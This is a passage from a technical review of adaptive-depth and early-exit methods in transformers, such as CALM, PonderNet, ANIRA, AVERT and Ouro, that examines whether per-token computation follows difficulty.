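Token-choice did worse than giving every token the same depth, even though it trained on 50% more text. One plausible reason is that its router has to predict how much depth a token needs before any loop has run. Expert-choice did better than fixed depth, but mostly because it could train on more text with the same compute. When both models trained on the same amount of text, expert-choice led by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance, though it used a third less compute.

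Bae and colleagues made expert-choice routing usable during generation by adding the same kind of extra loss as mixture-of-depths. In the trained model, selected tokens had scores close to 1 and the rest had scores close to 0. Bae and colleagues list this as a drawback because the capacity is hard to change after training when the best rejected tokens score about the same as the worst. For the same reason, an observer learns hardly anything from the raw score beyond the yes-or-no decision.

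### Exiting when the prediction looks settled

In early exit, each token has to pass only its own confidence test and doesn't compete with other tokens. *Depth-Adaptive Transformer* (Elbayad, 2019) trained transformers that could make predictions from several layers, extending Graves's adaptive computation time from one repeated set of weights to a stack of different layers. It trained the halting module using simple rules, called oracles, that supply a target depth for each training example. Some versions chose one depth for a whole sequence, and others chose a depth for each token.

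Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022), in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (CALM), used a model with an encoder, which reads the whole input at full depth, and an eight-layer decoder, which writes the output. After each decoder layer, CALM computes a confidence between 0 and 1, and the token exits at the first layer where the confidence reaches a threshold. They compared three measures of confidence:

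- The softmax response is the gap between the two highest probabilities in the prediction at that layer.
- Hidden-state saturation is the cosine similarity between the states after this layer and the one before, so it is high when the layer barely turned the state.
- The early-exit classifier is a linear layer that estimates whether the top token at this layer is also the top token after the last layer.

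The classifier learns from agreement with the last layer, whether or not that layer is right, so an early exit suggests only that the model has already reached the answer the last layer would give.

The next table gives the average number of decoder layers used per token for all three measures under the same limit on how far the output could differ from the full model's. The last row is an oracle that exits at the first layer whose top token matches the last layer's. It is useful only for comparison, since it needs the last layer's prediction in advance.

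| Measure | News summaries | English–French translation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 5.73 | 3.35 | 1.65 |
| Hidden-state saturation | 8.00 | 7.68 | 2.00 |
| Early-exit classifier | 7.16 | 5.50 | 2.59 |
| Oracle | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |

For the same model and task, exit depth differs by a factor of up to 2.3 between measures. The order of the measures also changes with the task. The classifier exits earlier than hidden-state saturation on summaries and translation, but later on question answering, where saturation exits at layer two, the earliest it can. On summaries, the top token first matched the final one after about one and a half layers on average, but the softmax response took nearly six to exit. Some of that gap may be genuine, since a top token can match early by luck and then change again before the final layer. Most of it probably comes from the tight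 limit on differences, which delayed exits. With a looser limit, the softmax response needed only 2.62 layers.

Using fewer layers did not always reduce the amount of arithmetic. The softmax response requires a prediction over the whole vocabulary after every layer, which more than doubled the decoder's arithmetic per token on the summaries. The model still ran 1.4 times as fast because the next layer can start while the confidence test is running.

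Schuster and colleagues also lowered the threshold as the output grew longer. An early mistake can send everything after it off course, while a late one has little left to disturb. With a base threshold $\lambda$, the threshold at position $t$ in an output of at most $N$ tokens is

$$\lambda_t = 0.9\,\lambda + 0.1\, e^{-\tau t/N}$$

kept between 0 and 1. They set $\tau$ to 4 for the softmax response and the classifier on summaries and translation. If $\lambda$ is 0.8, the threshold falls from 0.82 at the start to about 0.72 at the end. A token with a confidence of 0.75 would go on to the next layer if it came at the start, but exit if it came after the first 30% of the maximum length. Comparing exit depths between the beginning and the end of a text is therefore misleading unless the observer corrects for the threshold.

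### What the guarantee covers

The base threshold comes from a calibration procedure. The operator chooses a tolerance $\delta$, a measure of how much two texts differ on a scale from 0 to 1, and an acceptable risk of error $\epsilon$, which Schuster and colleagues set to 5%. The procedure runs the early-exit model and the full model on a set of sample prompts, starting with a strict threshold and lowering it in steps. At each step it tests whether the average difference is convincingly below the tolerance. A simple version of the test computes

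$$p = e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of prompts and $\hat{E}$ is the average difference measured on them, provided it is below $\delta$. The threshold passes if $p$ is at most $\epsilon$. With 500 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, a measured difference of 0.04 gives a $p$ of 0.027 and passes, but 0.05 gives 0.082 and fails. The procedure stops at the first failure and keeps the last threshold that passed. If none did, the model runs all its layers.

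With 95% confidence, the average difference between the early-exit and full-model outputs will stay within the tolerance on new prompts from the same source. This guarantee does not limit the difference for any single output or cover other kinds of prompts. Because the comparison is with the full model's output, copying the full model's errors counts as perfect agreement. An alternative version compares both outputs with human-written references and limits how much worse the early-exit output may be. Neither version tests whether a token's exit depth matches its difficulty.

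*LayerSkip* (2024), a method from Meta, checks early predictions instead of bounding their errors statistically. To make these predictions more accurate, it randomly drops layers during training, later ones more often, and has every layer share one output layer. During generation, the early layers draft tokens, and the remaining layers verify and correct them. These corrections may be more informative to an observer than the exit itself, because they mark where the later layers changed the prediction.

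### Stopping when nothing changes

Huginn, the research model trained with random loop counts, has no halting gate. In training, all the tokens in a sequence got the same number of loops, so training didn't teach the model to give some tokens more loops than others. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, added a rule after training that stops the loops when the Kullback–Leibler divergence between successive predictions falls below 0.0005. This limit is strict, since a prediction split evenly between two tokens can shift only to about 51.5% and 48.5% and still count as settled.

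Huginn's rule can stop on a prediction that is stable but not confident. After "The capital of", the gap in probability between the two most likely countries stays small at every layer, so CALM's softmax response rule would run the token through the whole stack. Huginn can stop as soon as the probabilities it assigns to countries stop changing. The two rules could therefore give the same token very different depths even if both are working as intended.

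The rule uses only a single loop of history, so a token would exit if its prediction paused for one loop, even if the prediction would have moved again afterward. This seems to do little harm in conversation. On MT-Bench, where a judge rates the model's replies, the model scored 5.63 at full depth and 5.56 with early exits.

Geiping and colleagues tested Huginn on the first 50 questions from several MMLU categories. On average, it ran 3.5 more loops before stopping on moral scenarios than on high-school mathematics. This gap may not mean that moral scenarios are harder, since Huginn's training data leaned heavily towards code and mathematics, and worked solutions contain many tokens that simply copy or continue a formula.

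The starting state also affects how many loops each token gets. Huginn normally starts each token from a random state. When Geiping and colleagues instead started each token from the previous token's final state, the average fell by one to two loops per token. The text and weights were the same, but part of the computation for each token had already been done at the previous token.

### A budget for each request

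A company that runs a language model may want to use more computation on some requests than on others. *AVERT* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) builds on existing Llama models and gives each request a budget $\Omega$, the average share of layers that its tokens should run. At each layer after the second, a router uses the token's state and the budget to compute one score for running the layer and one for skipping it, then takes the option with the higher score. The router doesn't track how much computation the request has already used, so it must have learned how often to run layers at each budget.

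Training adds a penalty for missing the budget,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{budget}} = \left|\bar{a} - \Omega\right|$$

where $\bar{a}$ is the share of layers that the request's tokens ran on average. In a model with 32 layers, one token with 12 layers and another with 20 meet a budget of 50% exactly. When Zheng and colleagues penalised each token's distance from the budget separately, output quality was lower at 12 of the 13 budgets they tested and equal at the other. When they removed the penalty altogether, the model ran over 99% of its layers at every budget tested, in line with what Graves wrote about unconstrained networks.

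The number of layers run can vary widely between tokens in the same response. At a budget of 60%, the model ran between 2 and 31 layers per token in one 125-token response, with an average of 19.6, or 61.3% of the total. Zheng and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with and without each layer. The layers the router skipped tended to have less effect on the generated token's rank in the prediction than the layers it ran. This is evidence that AVERT's routing tracks how much a layer contributes to the current prediction, though the comparison doesn't measure the effect on later tokens.

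Raising the exit threshold in Ouro can only postpone a token's exit, but raising the budget in AVERT can make a token skip a layer that it ran at a lower budget, even when the text is identical. This happens because the budget affects every router, and each router's decision changes the state that the next router receives. A log made at one budget is therefore not enough to determine which layers the token would run at another.

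In some systems, a token's depth depends on other people's requests. Servers process several requests together in a batch, and GateSkip, one of the methods that Zheng and colleagues compared with AVERT, ranks tokens across the whole batch. At a budget of 40%, it ran every layer when a request was alone, 63% of them with two requests in the batch, and about 30% with eight or sixteen. A lone token probably always passes because the cutoff comes from its own score. The quality of the answers fell from 3.01 to 1.02 on a five-point scale as the batches grew. A drop in computation under GateSkip may therefore mean only that the server was processing more requests together.

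### What each decision depends on

The table below lists these influences, with Ouro's learned gate for comparison. A token's own state already includes what attention has brought in from earlier text, so the third column lists only influences beyond that state. Training and generation have separate rows where their rules differ.

| Method | What the rule reads from the token | Other influences on the decision | What the developer or operator sets |
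|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro's gate | State after each loop | None | Exit threshold |
| Mixture-of-depths, training | Score before each routed block | Scores of all tokens in the sequence, including later ones | Capacity |
| Mixture-of-depths, generation | Score or predictor's output | None | Capacity, through training |
| Expert-choice recursion, training | Score before each loop | Scores of the other tokens still active, including later ones | Capacity of each loop |
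| Expert-choice recursion, generation | Score before each loop | None | Capacity of each loop, through training |
| Token-choice recursion | Scores before the first loop | None | Strength of the balancing penalty in training |
| CALM | Confidence after each layer | Position in the output, if the threshold decays | Tolerance, which determines the threshold |
| Huginn | Change in the prediction between loops | Random starting state, or the previous token's final state | Divergence limit |
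| GateSkip | Score at each attention or MLP step | Scores of other tokens in the batch, including other requests | Budget for the batch |
| AVERT | State before each layer | None | Budget for the request |

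## Where difficulty is known, does computation follow it?

A halting gate that reads only a token's own state can respond to anything in that state, such as the length of the input or the progress of a calculation. To test whether it responds to difficulty, researchers use artificial problems of adjustable size. They train the network on only the problems and their answers, then compare its step counts with problem size.

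Even on problems of known difficulty, the number of steps depends on the method. For example, computing parity means determining whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. For a 64-bit string, reading one bit at a time takes 64 steps, while repeatedly combining the bits in pairs takes six rounds. A network could also process eight bits per step and finish in eight steps. All three counts rise with the length of the string, but at different rates, so an observer who doesn't know the method can expect the count to rise but can't predict how fast.

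### ACT's original tests

Graves gave his parity network the whole string at once, as a vector of 64 numbers. Between 1 and 64 of them were 1 or −1 and the rest were 0, and the network had to determine whether the number of 1s was odd. Without ACT, it made a single pass and was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%.

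In the more successful networks, ponder time (the number of updates per input) grew roughly linearly with the number of non-zero elements. The slope was generally steeper at lower penalties. Graves speculates that a higher penalty leads the network to process larger chunks in each step. At some of the lowest penalties, ponder time rose sharply after about 32 bits, which suggests that those networks used an inefficient method.

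When the penalty was too high, ponder time stayed roughly constant while the error rate rose steeply with the number of bits. Anyone judging difficulty by ponder time would have rated a 60-bit problem no harder than a five-bit one, although the network was far more likely to get it wrong.

The number of steps matched the work required most closely in the addition task. The network received up to five numbers in turn, each with one to five digits, and had to output the running total. It solved the task at every penalty Graves tried, and ponder time rose roughly linearly with the number of digits. The most efficient networks added about one step for each digit, as in long addition on paper.

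On logic problems, computation followed difficulty only in part. Each input listed one to ten logic gates, such as AND or XOR, for the network to apply one after another. Ponder time rose as expected from five gates to ten. But it was also high for the easiest inputs, similar to that for some of the hardest, and some networks took more than ten steps to evaluate a single gate. Graves suggests that the networks learned one solution for short lists and another for long ones, since the error rate of networks without ACT jumped after five gates. That would explain a break at five gates, but not the high ponder time on the easiest inputs.

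In the sorting task, the network received numbers one at a time and then had to output their order. Most of the computation came in a spike near the end of the input, and the spike was much higher for longer lists. A number's step count therefore depended mainly on its position in the list and was a poor guide to how hard that number was to place. Some of the difficulty was also unrelated to the amount of computation, because two numbers were occasionally so close that the network had trouble telling which was larger.

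### PonderNet on longer strings

Banino and colleagues tested PonderNet on harder parity problems than it had seen in training. The vectors had 96 elements, of which 1 to 48 were non-zero in training and 49 to 96 in the test. Averaged over ten random starting points, PonderNet's accuracy was almost perfect, while ACT's stayed at chance. PonderNet took about five steps, compared with about three on the original 64-element task.

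The test problems had about 72 non-zero elements on average, so a network that took five steps processed around 14 of them per step. The number of steps rose with difficulty, but far more slowly than the number of non-zero elements. The comparison also uses only two averages, so we can't tell from it whether a problem with 90 non-zero elements received more steps than one with 60.

PonderNet's other tests give less evidence about whether computation follows difficulty. On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of questions about short stories, a transformer with PonderNet solved all 20 in 1,658 steps, compared with 10,161 for the Universal Transformer with ACT. In another test, the model had to link two pictures through a third that it had seen paired with each of them. PonderNet got 97.9% right and the Universal Transformer 85.6%. A model could use few steps and answer accurately without giving harder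 questions more steps.

### One transformer with two deciders

PonderNet made one halting decision per problem. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) studies decisions for individual tokens using ANIRA, a small looped transformer with two interchangeable halting mechanisms. Each token passes through an ordinary layer, then through a shared block a variable number of times, then through a final layer. Once a token exits the shared block, its state there stays fixed, and later tokens attend to the keys and values from that state.

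In the early version, a decider reads the token's state before the first loop and predicts a probability for every possible depth, and the model uses the most likely depth. In the online version, the decider reads the state after each loop, and the token exits by the same rule as in Ouro, with a threshold of 0.5. Both deciders are small, with about 8% of the model's parameters, because a large early decider could do the looped computation itself and work out the stopping point in advance, which would make the comparison pointless.

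Both versions minimise the same objective,

$$L = L_{\mathrm{CE}} + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p), \qquad p(d) \propto b^{-d}$$

where $L_{\mathrm{CE}}$ is the token loss, $q$ is the exit distribution and $p$ is a depth prior that favours shallow exits when $b$ is above 1. The second term expands to

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = -H(q) + (\log b)\, \mathbb{E}_q[d] + \text{const}$$

This is Ouro's entropy term plus a penalty of $\log b$ for each expected loop. The penalty applies to every token, but the token loss includes only answer tokens.

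Moosa and colleagues trained separate models on five groups of tasks:

| Task | What the model has to do | What sets the difficulty | Maximum loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| MANO | Evaluate an expression in arithmetic modulo 23, where only the remainder after division by 23 counts | Number of operators, 3 to 16 in training | 14 |
| BREVO | List every node that a given node in a graph depends on, in the right order | Number of nodes, 3 to 30 | 6 |
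| DEPO | Follow a chain of links for a given number of steps | Number of steps, up to 4 | 6 |
| CLRS-Text | Give the result of textbook algorithms such as sorting or finding shortest paths | Size of the input | 6 |
| LANO | Continue a text that follows an artificial grammar | Ambiguity of the text so far | 6 |

BREVO is like working out which packages a program needs and the order in which to install them. CLRS-Text normally includes worked steps for each problem, but Moosa and colleagues removed them so the model had to solve the problems in its loops. One model learned all 23 resulting tasks.

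Average depth on the answer tokens rose with the number of operators on MANO, nodes on BREVO and links on DEPO, and generally with input size on CLRS-Text. Accuracy was 94.3% on MANO and 100% on BREVO, and on both tasks the online version reached that accuracy with fewer loops than the early version. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained looped models on MANO without a halting gate. They found that the hidden states still reflected difficulty, so the gate need not be the source of the pattern.

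The rise in depth was sometimes small. On sorting, both versions averaged roughly 2.4 to 3 loops for lists of 4 to 36 numbers. A difference of half a loop is easy to see in an average over many problems, but a list's length would be hard to infer from the depth of a single token.

The pattern also depends on the stage of training. On MANO and BREVO, depth first rose, often close to the maximum, while the model learned to solve easy problems and then hard ones. It fell only later, while accuracy held steady. A gate from early in training could therefore give most problems nearly the same large number of loops.

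### Difficulty that changes from token to token

Because LANO has no single setting for difficulty, Moosa and colleagues ran a parser over text the model had generated and recorded how much work the parser did at each token. One measure, parse-space expansion, counts the partial readings of the sentence that are still open. They compared it with the expected depth using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two quantities put the tokens in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was +0.67 for the early decider and +0.46 for the online one. Correlations were similar for the number of additions and multiplications the parser performed, at +0.62 to +0.65 for the early decider and +0.46 to +0.49 for the online one.

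In this experiment $b$ was 1, so training did not penalize loops. The correlations are more impressive because nothing pushed the deciders to save computation on easy tokens. But parse-space expansion counts partial readings from every possible starting point, and a longer text has more starting points, so position alone could explain some of the correlation if depth also tends to rise towards the end of a text.

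BREVO allows a closer look, because the correct order of the answer comes from a depth-first search. This procedure follows one chain of dependencies to its end, then steps back and tries the next. For each node in the answer, it is possible to say exactly how far the search has got. Moosa and colleagues used linear regression to relate the expected depth at each answer token to four properties of the node, comparing only graphs of the same size:

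| Property of the node | Early decider | Online decider |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes in the answer that directly depend on it | +0.134 | +0.168 |
| Its depth in the search | −0.005 | +0.302 |
| Nodes ready for output at that point | +0.047 | +0.171 |
| Nodes that become ready once it is output | −0.079 | −0.286 |

Each figure is the change in expected loops when its property increases by one and the others stay the same. If a node is four levels deeper in the search, the online decider gives it about 1.2 more loops, while the number from the early decider practically doesn't change.

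Moosa and colleagues conclude that the early decider relies on the structure of the graph, while the online decider follows the state of the search. The coefficients alone don't quite support this contrast, since the number of dependent nodes, a structural property, has a larger coefficient for the online decider. A better argument is how much variation each property explains that the others don't. For the early decider, this was 28 percentage points for graph size, about 4 for the number of dependent nodes, and less than 1 for each property of the search. For the online decider, it was about 5 points for graph size and between 3.6 and 5.2 for each property of the search, so the online decider seems to use both kinds of information.

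An early decider has to commit to a depth after one layer, when the model has had little chance to compute where it is in the search. The online decider's depths are therefore more informative about the progress of a calculation. However, the regression can't establish that the loops carry out the search.

### Work done while reading the question

MANO writes each operator before the two values it applies to. The expression

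$$+\;\times\;5\;6\;-\;9\;2$$

means (5 × 6) + (9 − 2), which is 37, or 14 modulo 23. A model can calculate 5 × 6 as soon as it has read the 6, before the rest of the expression arrives. Moosa and colleagues fitted a formula to the early decider's depths on such tokens, based on what a reader would know at each point. For the first operand position after an operator, for example, it gives a number 1.5 loops and another operator 1.1 loops or more, depending on how many operators are still waiting for values. Applied to this expression, it gives:

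| Token | + | × | 5 | 6 | − | 9 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops from the formula | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

Depth peaks at the minus sign, right after 5 × 6 ends. If the part just completed had contained six operators instead of one, the formula would predict 8.1 loops at the minus sign. This fits a model that evaluates each part of the expression shortly after reading it. The formula explains about 63% of the variation in depth, so the depth at individual tokens can still differ considerably from the prediction.

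The token loss covers only the answer, so the model is not trained to predict anything at the question tokens. Training still penalizes loops on those tokens, so extra loops there are worthwhile only if they help the answer tokens, which use the results through attention. The minus sign is not hard to process, so its high depth more likely reflects computation on the preceding symbols that a later token uses.

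### Plausible depths, wrong answers

The training set for CLRS-Text covers only some input sizes, so Moosa and colleagues could test the model on unseen sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply, even at sizes between those in the training set. Depth still tracked input size, so the model could run a reasonable number of loops on an unfamiliar size and give a wrong answer.

In tests on MANO expressions with up to 30 operators, the early and online versions of ANIRA failed beyond the 16 operators seen in training, as did a looped model with fixed depth and an ordinary transformer. The online version's accuracy declined more gradually than that of the early and fixed-depth models, but was still low. Models without a halting decision failed in much the same way, so the halting mechanism is unlikely to be the main cause. The limit of 14 loops may have contributed to the failures on MANO, but it can't explain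 those on CLRS-Text, where the model also failed at some sizes smaller than ones it had mastered.

PonderNet's success on long parity strings is compatible with this, because extrapolation depends on two separate things. The halting mechanism has to allocate more steps to larger problems, and the repeated computation has to remain correct when it runs for longer or on a larger input. A model can do the first from input length alone. PonderNet did both on parity, while ANIRA did only the first on CLRS-Text.

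Parity is also an unusually easy test of the second. The network needs to remember only whether the count so far is odd or even, however long the string is, while a MANO expression can require holding many intermediate results at once, and the CLRS-Text model has to learn 23 different procedures. Parity's input format helps too, because PonderNet always received 96 elements. If the non-zero ones were scattered at random, as the description suggests, it had learned to handle every position before the test. A MANO expression longer than those in training puts tokens at positions the model has never encountered.

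Looped transformers can sometimes solve harder problems than those they were trained on. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) set the number of loops equal to the problem's length and trained on lengths below 20. The models then handled longer parity, copying and addition problems better than transformers trained in the usual way. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that running more loops after training let models chain more facts, although too many loops hurt performance on the most complex questions.

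Success can also vary between training runs of the same model. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of up to 19 digits and tested them on numbers of 20 to 60 digits. Among runs that did equally well on the training lengths, some stayed accurate on longer numbers and others soon lost accuracy. When the number of loops matched the number of digits, accuracy on the longer problems had a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points across runs. For ordinary transformers it was below one point, because they all failed at these lengths.

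These figures count a problem as solved if any tested number of loops gave the right answer, so a bad stopping rule could not have caused the collapses. Instead, some runs had learned a computation that did not work on longer numbers. Varying the number of loops at random during training made the runs more alike. A stopping rule that Kuo and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning adapted to the length of the input and often improved accuracy and consistency. But they warn that such a rule can stabilise a computation that still fails on longer problems. Similarly, ANIRA's deciders set sensible depths even when the answers were wrong.

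### Harder word problems

Moosa and colleagues then added both deciders to a looped version of a Llama language model and trained it further on about five billion tokens of mathematical text. They tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics questions in three versions. The second version adds one clause to each question and the third adds two. The baseline model always ran eight loops.

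| Version | Fixed depth: accuracy | Early: accuracy | Early: average loops | Online: accuracy | Online: average loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 46.26% | 45.70% | 6.060 | 43.68% | 4.108 |
| One more clause | 23.54% | 24.06% | 6.004 | 23.02% | 4.105 |
| Two more clauses | 5.80% | 5.80% | 5.982 | 5.08% | 4.001 |

Accuracy fell from about 46% in the first row to 6% in the last, but average depth decreased only slightly, when it should have increased if it followed difficulty. An observer who saw only the depths could not have told that the questions in the last row were harder than those in the first.

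The deciders may still have been working as intended. The baseline ran eight loops on every token, and its accuracy fell just as far. Going from the early version's six loops to eight brought practically no benefit on any version of the questions, so there was little reason for a decider that weighs improvement against added computation to use more loops on the hard ones. The result is evidence against using depth to measure difficulty, but much weaker evidence against using it to measure whether more loops would help.

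Averages could also hide a response to difficulty at a few important tokens. In a 100-token answer, raising one token from six loops to eight raises the average by only 0.02 loops. Moosa and colleagues acknowledge that the number of clauses is a coarse measure that doesn't identify which tokens are difficult, and that mathematics is only one kind of natural language.

Depth can track difficulty in word problems under other conditions. It did for the halting head of Wang and colleagues when the threshold for continuing was low. But that head learned from labels showing whether more loops would help, whereas ANIRA's deciders learned from the ordinary token loss and a penalty for depth.

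## In ordinary text, which tokens get more computation?

In a news article, nobody sets the difficulty of each word in advance. Researchers who want to know whether a model computes longer on difficult tokens therefore need a measure of difficulty, and published studies use three without always separating them. A token may count as difficult because its loss is high, because the entropy of the prediction is high, or because more computation would lower the loss. With $\ell_n$ for the token loss after $n$ loops and $N$ for the maximum, the loss that more computation removes is

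$$G = \ell_1 - \ell_N$$

The three measures can rank the same tokens differently. The figures below are invented and in nats. The last row assumes that the model favours "Sydney" after one loop and the correct token by the fourth.

| Next token | Entropy after one loop | Loss after one loop | Loss after four loops | Loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of" after "a lack" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
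| A random digit in an ID number | 2.30 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" | 0.39 | 3.00 | 0.10 | 2.90 |

The random digit has by far the highest entropy, while the entropy for "Canberra" is nearly as low as for "of". Loss is high for both the digit and "Canberra". A gate meant to save computation should continue only for "Canberra". Removed loss is the least convenient of the three measures to compute, because it requires running every loop and knowing the next token.

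### Pauses in Wikipedia text

Graves tested adaptive computation time on raw Wikipedia text, including its markup. His recurrent network read one byte at a time, roughly one character, and predicted the next. The extra updates barely improved its predictions, and it used far fewer of them per input than on the artificial problems. However, it used more updates at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops.

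The network's ponder time rose at the opening brackets of markup tags but stayed low during two ID numbers, which are random data, even though loss and entropy were both high there. Graves therefore hoped that computation time would separate structure from noise better than loss or entropy.

ACT's time penalty gives a reason to expect little computation on random digits, because more computation would not help predict them. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one network processing two short stretches of text. Ponder time alone also cannot distinguish noise from structure, because easy text gets little computation too. An observer would have to combine it with entropy. When computation is low, high entropy suggests noise and low entropy suggests an easy prediction.

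The extra computation at commas and full stops is harder to explain, because a space almost always follows. The next byte is therefore easy to predict, and neither loss nor entropy rises. Graves speculates that the network is preparing to predict the next word, clause or sentence, and points out that human readers also pause at such boundaries. ACT's training allows for this because the gradient for a halting value includes the effect of the outgoing state on all later predictions. An extra update at a comma can therefore be worthwhile even if it doesn't help predict the space that follows.

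### More steps for tokens with high loss

Graves found that his model used little computation on unpredictable ID numbers. *AdaPonderLM* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its gates give more steps to tokens with high loss. The model can run a whole transformer several times. After each pass, it averages the input vectors of all possible next tokens, weighted by their predicted probabilities, and adds the result, scaled by a gate value, to the token's own input for the next pass. When the gate value falls below 0.0001, computation for that token stops permanently, and later passes reuse its stored keys and values.

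The training penalty pushes down only the lowest tenth of the gate values. The developer therefore largely determines how much computation the gates remove (about 10% in this case), while the network learns where to remove it.

Song and colleagues grouped tokens from validation text by the step at which a 410-million-parameter model stopped processing them. Mean loss was lowest for tokens that stopped at step 2, at about 1.0 nats, and rose with each further step to a high of about 2.5 at step 4. Tokens that stopped at step 1 had a higher loss than those that stopped at step 2, so the tokens that got the least computation were not the easiest to predict. The mean at step 4 was only about 0.2 nats above the model's average validation loss of 2.29.

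These losses don't show how much the additional steps helped. A smaller model, with 70 million parameters, gives some idea. With three, four and five steps for every token, its loss was 2.738, 2.728 and 2.725 nats. With up to five steps and the gates removing about 10% of the computation, it averaged about 4.5 steps per token and its loss was 2.729, about the same as with a fixed four. In this model, varying the number of steps by token therefore gave no lower loss than using four steps for every token.

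Song and colleagues also compared the 410-million-parameter model's learned policy with fixed schedules that used the same amount of computation. One schedule kept the same share of tokens at every step, and others reduced the share geometrically. The learned policy had the lowest loss, which Song and colleagues take as evidence that it gives computation to the right tokens. But the fixed schedules appear to have used the same gates to choose tokens, dropping those with the lowest values at each step. They differed from the learned policy in how many tokens stopped at each step. Dropping random tokens would have tested the choice of tokens, as random scores did for mixture-of-depths.

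### Nearly the same depth for every token

The released Ouro models show much less variation. Mishra and colleagues recorded exits across all their benchmarks at thresholds between 0.3 and 0.5. Most tokens exited after the second loop at the low end of this range and after the third at the high end. Almost none exited after the first, and neighbouring tokens almost never differed by two or more loops. Exits varied least in the versions trained to write out long reasoning. At a threshold of 0.3, essentially every prompt token and about 80% of generated tokens exited after the second loop.

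Mishra and colleagues conclude that Ouro behaves roughly like a model with a fixed, lower depth, and that this undermines the claim that it adjusts computation to difficulty. They had expected at least filler tokens to exit after one loop.

The paper's benchmark results suggest that the remaining variation matters. The larger reasoning model averaged 48.9% on six mathematics, science and programming benchmarks when every token got two loops, and 61.8% with three. When the gate set each token's stopping point, with a threshold of 0.3, tokens averaged 2.30 loops and the model scored 58.5%. So 30% of the extra computation produced roughly three quarters of the improvement. A control that gives the extra loops to randomly chosen tokens would be needed to show how much of this comes from the gate's choices, but the result is hard to reconcile with a gate that ignores the differences between tokens.

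The thresholds Mishra and colleagues used also hide some of what the gate has learned. At a threshold of 0.05, the tokens that stop after one loop would gain nothing from more. At their thresholds, these tokens exit later, alongside tokens that needed the additional loops.

### A prior for each token or for the whole batch

Mishra and colleagues attribute the uniform exits to Ouro's depth prior. Training pulls every token's exit distribution towards the same even spread over four loops, whether the token is a comma or the result of a calculation. They call this local enforcement. Under their alternative, global enforcement, the penalty applies only to the average exit distribution across a training batch, so individual tokens can exit at any depth as long as the average stays close to the prior.

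The difference between the two penalties has a simple form. Let $\pi_i$ be the exit distribution of token $i$, $\bar{\pi}$ the average over $M$ tokens, and $p$ the prior. Then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, p) = \mathrm{KL}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, p) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathrm{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \bar{\pi})$$

The left side is the local penalty, and the first term on the right is the global one. The last term measures how far each token's exit distribution departs from the average, which is how much information it carries about the token. Local enforcement therefore penalises the variation between tokens that an observer would like to read.

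Suppose that four tokens each exit at a different loop with certainty. Their average exit distribution is uniform, so with a uniform prior the global penalty is zero. The local penalty is the full $\log 4$ per token, or 0.07 nats at Ouro's usual strength. Such a gate can still lower the total loss under the local penalty, but only if choosing the right loops reduces the average token loss by more than 0.07 nats.

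To compare the two, Mishra and colleagues trained 160-million-parameter models of Ouro's design on 20 billion tokens of educational web text. Each pair of models saw the same text in the same order. The table gives the share of neighbouring token pairs whose exit depths differed by at least two loops, measured on one text of 2,048 tokens for each prior. The Poisson prior peaks at loop two, while the geometric prior falls steadily from loop one.

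| Prior | Average depth of the prior | Large jumps, local | Large jumps, global |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.50 | 1.9% | 13.2% |
| Geometric | 2.07 | 2.5% | 20.9% |
| Poisson | 2.16 | 0.2% | 19.2% |

With the Poisson prior, both models averaged about three loops per token, but the global model distributed this computation much less evenly. Its exit distributions were also more confident, and changing the threshold had little effect on them. In the local model, most tokens changed their exit loop together. At one point in training, the majority switched from exiting after loop four to exiting after loop three.

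Jumps show that depth varies, but not that it follows difficulty, because a gate that picked one of the four loops at random for each token would produce large jumps 37.5% of the time. Mishra and colleagues base their claim about difficulty on looking at a few samples, and report no correlation with loss, entropy or removed loss.

The local prior may also be only part of the reason for the uniform exits in the released models. Ouro's gate had a second stage of training, which used no prior and trained the gate on labels based on the improvement at each loop. Those labels may have contributed to the pattern. The small models had no such stage, so their results show that local enforcement can produce uniform exits on its own.

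### Do commas get more computation or less?

Mishra and colleagues report that easy tokens, such as commas, semicolons, spaces and words that are obvious from the preceding text, exit early under global enforcement. Graves's network, by contrast, used more computation at spaces and punctuation.

Mishra and colleagues printed the exit depths that the global model with the Poisson prior gave for 100 tokens of a text about food safety. These depths don't fit their description well. Four of the five commas and all three semicolons went through all four loops. The words that exited after one loop include "Department", "lack", "part" and "result", which aren't filler. But the next token was almost certain in each case, with "of" following the first three and a comma following "result" in "As a result,".

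So the depth printed beside "lack" presumably belongs to the prediction of "of". The next table compares the two ways of assigning the depths in the passage. The middle column gives the average number of loops the model ran at each kind of token, and the right column gives the average at the token before, where the model was predicting that kind of token.

| Token | Average loops when read | Average loops when predicted |
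|---|---|---|
| "of" (5) | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Comma (5) | 3.8 | 2.3 |
| Semicolon (3) | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Full stop (4) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Space on its own (3) | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| All tokens (100) | 3.2 | 3.2 |

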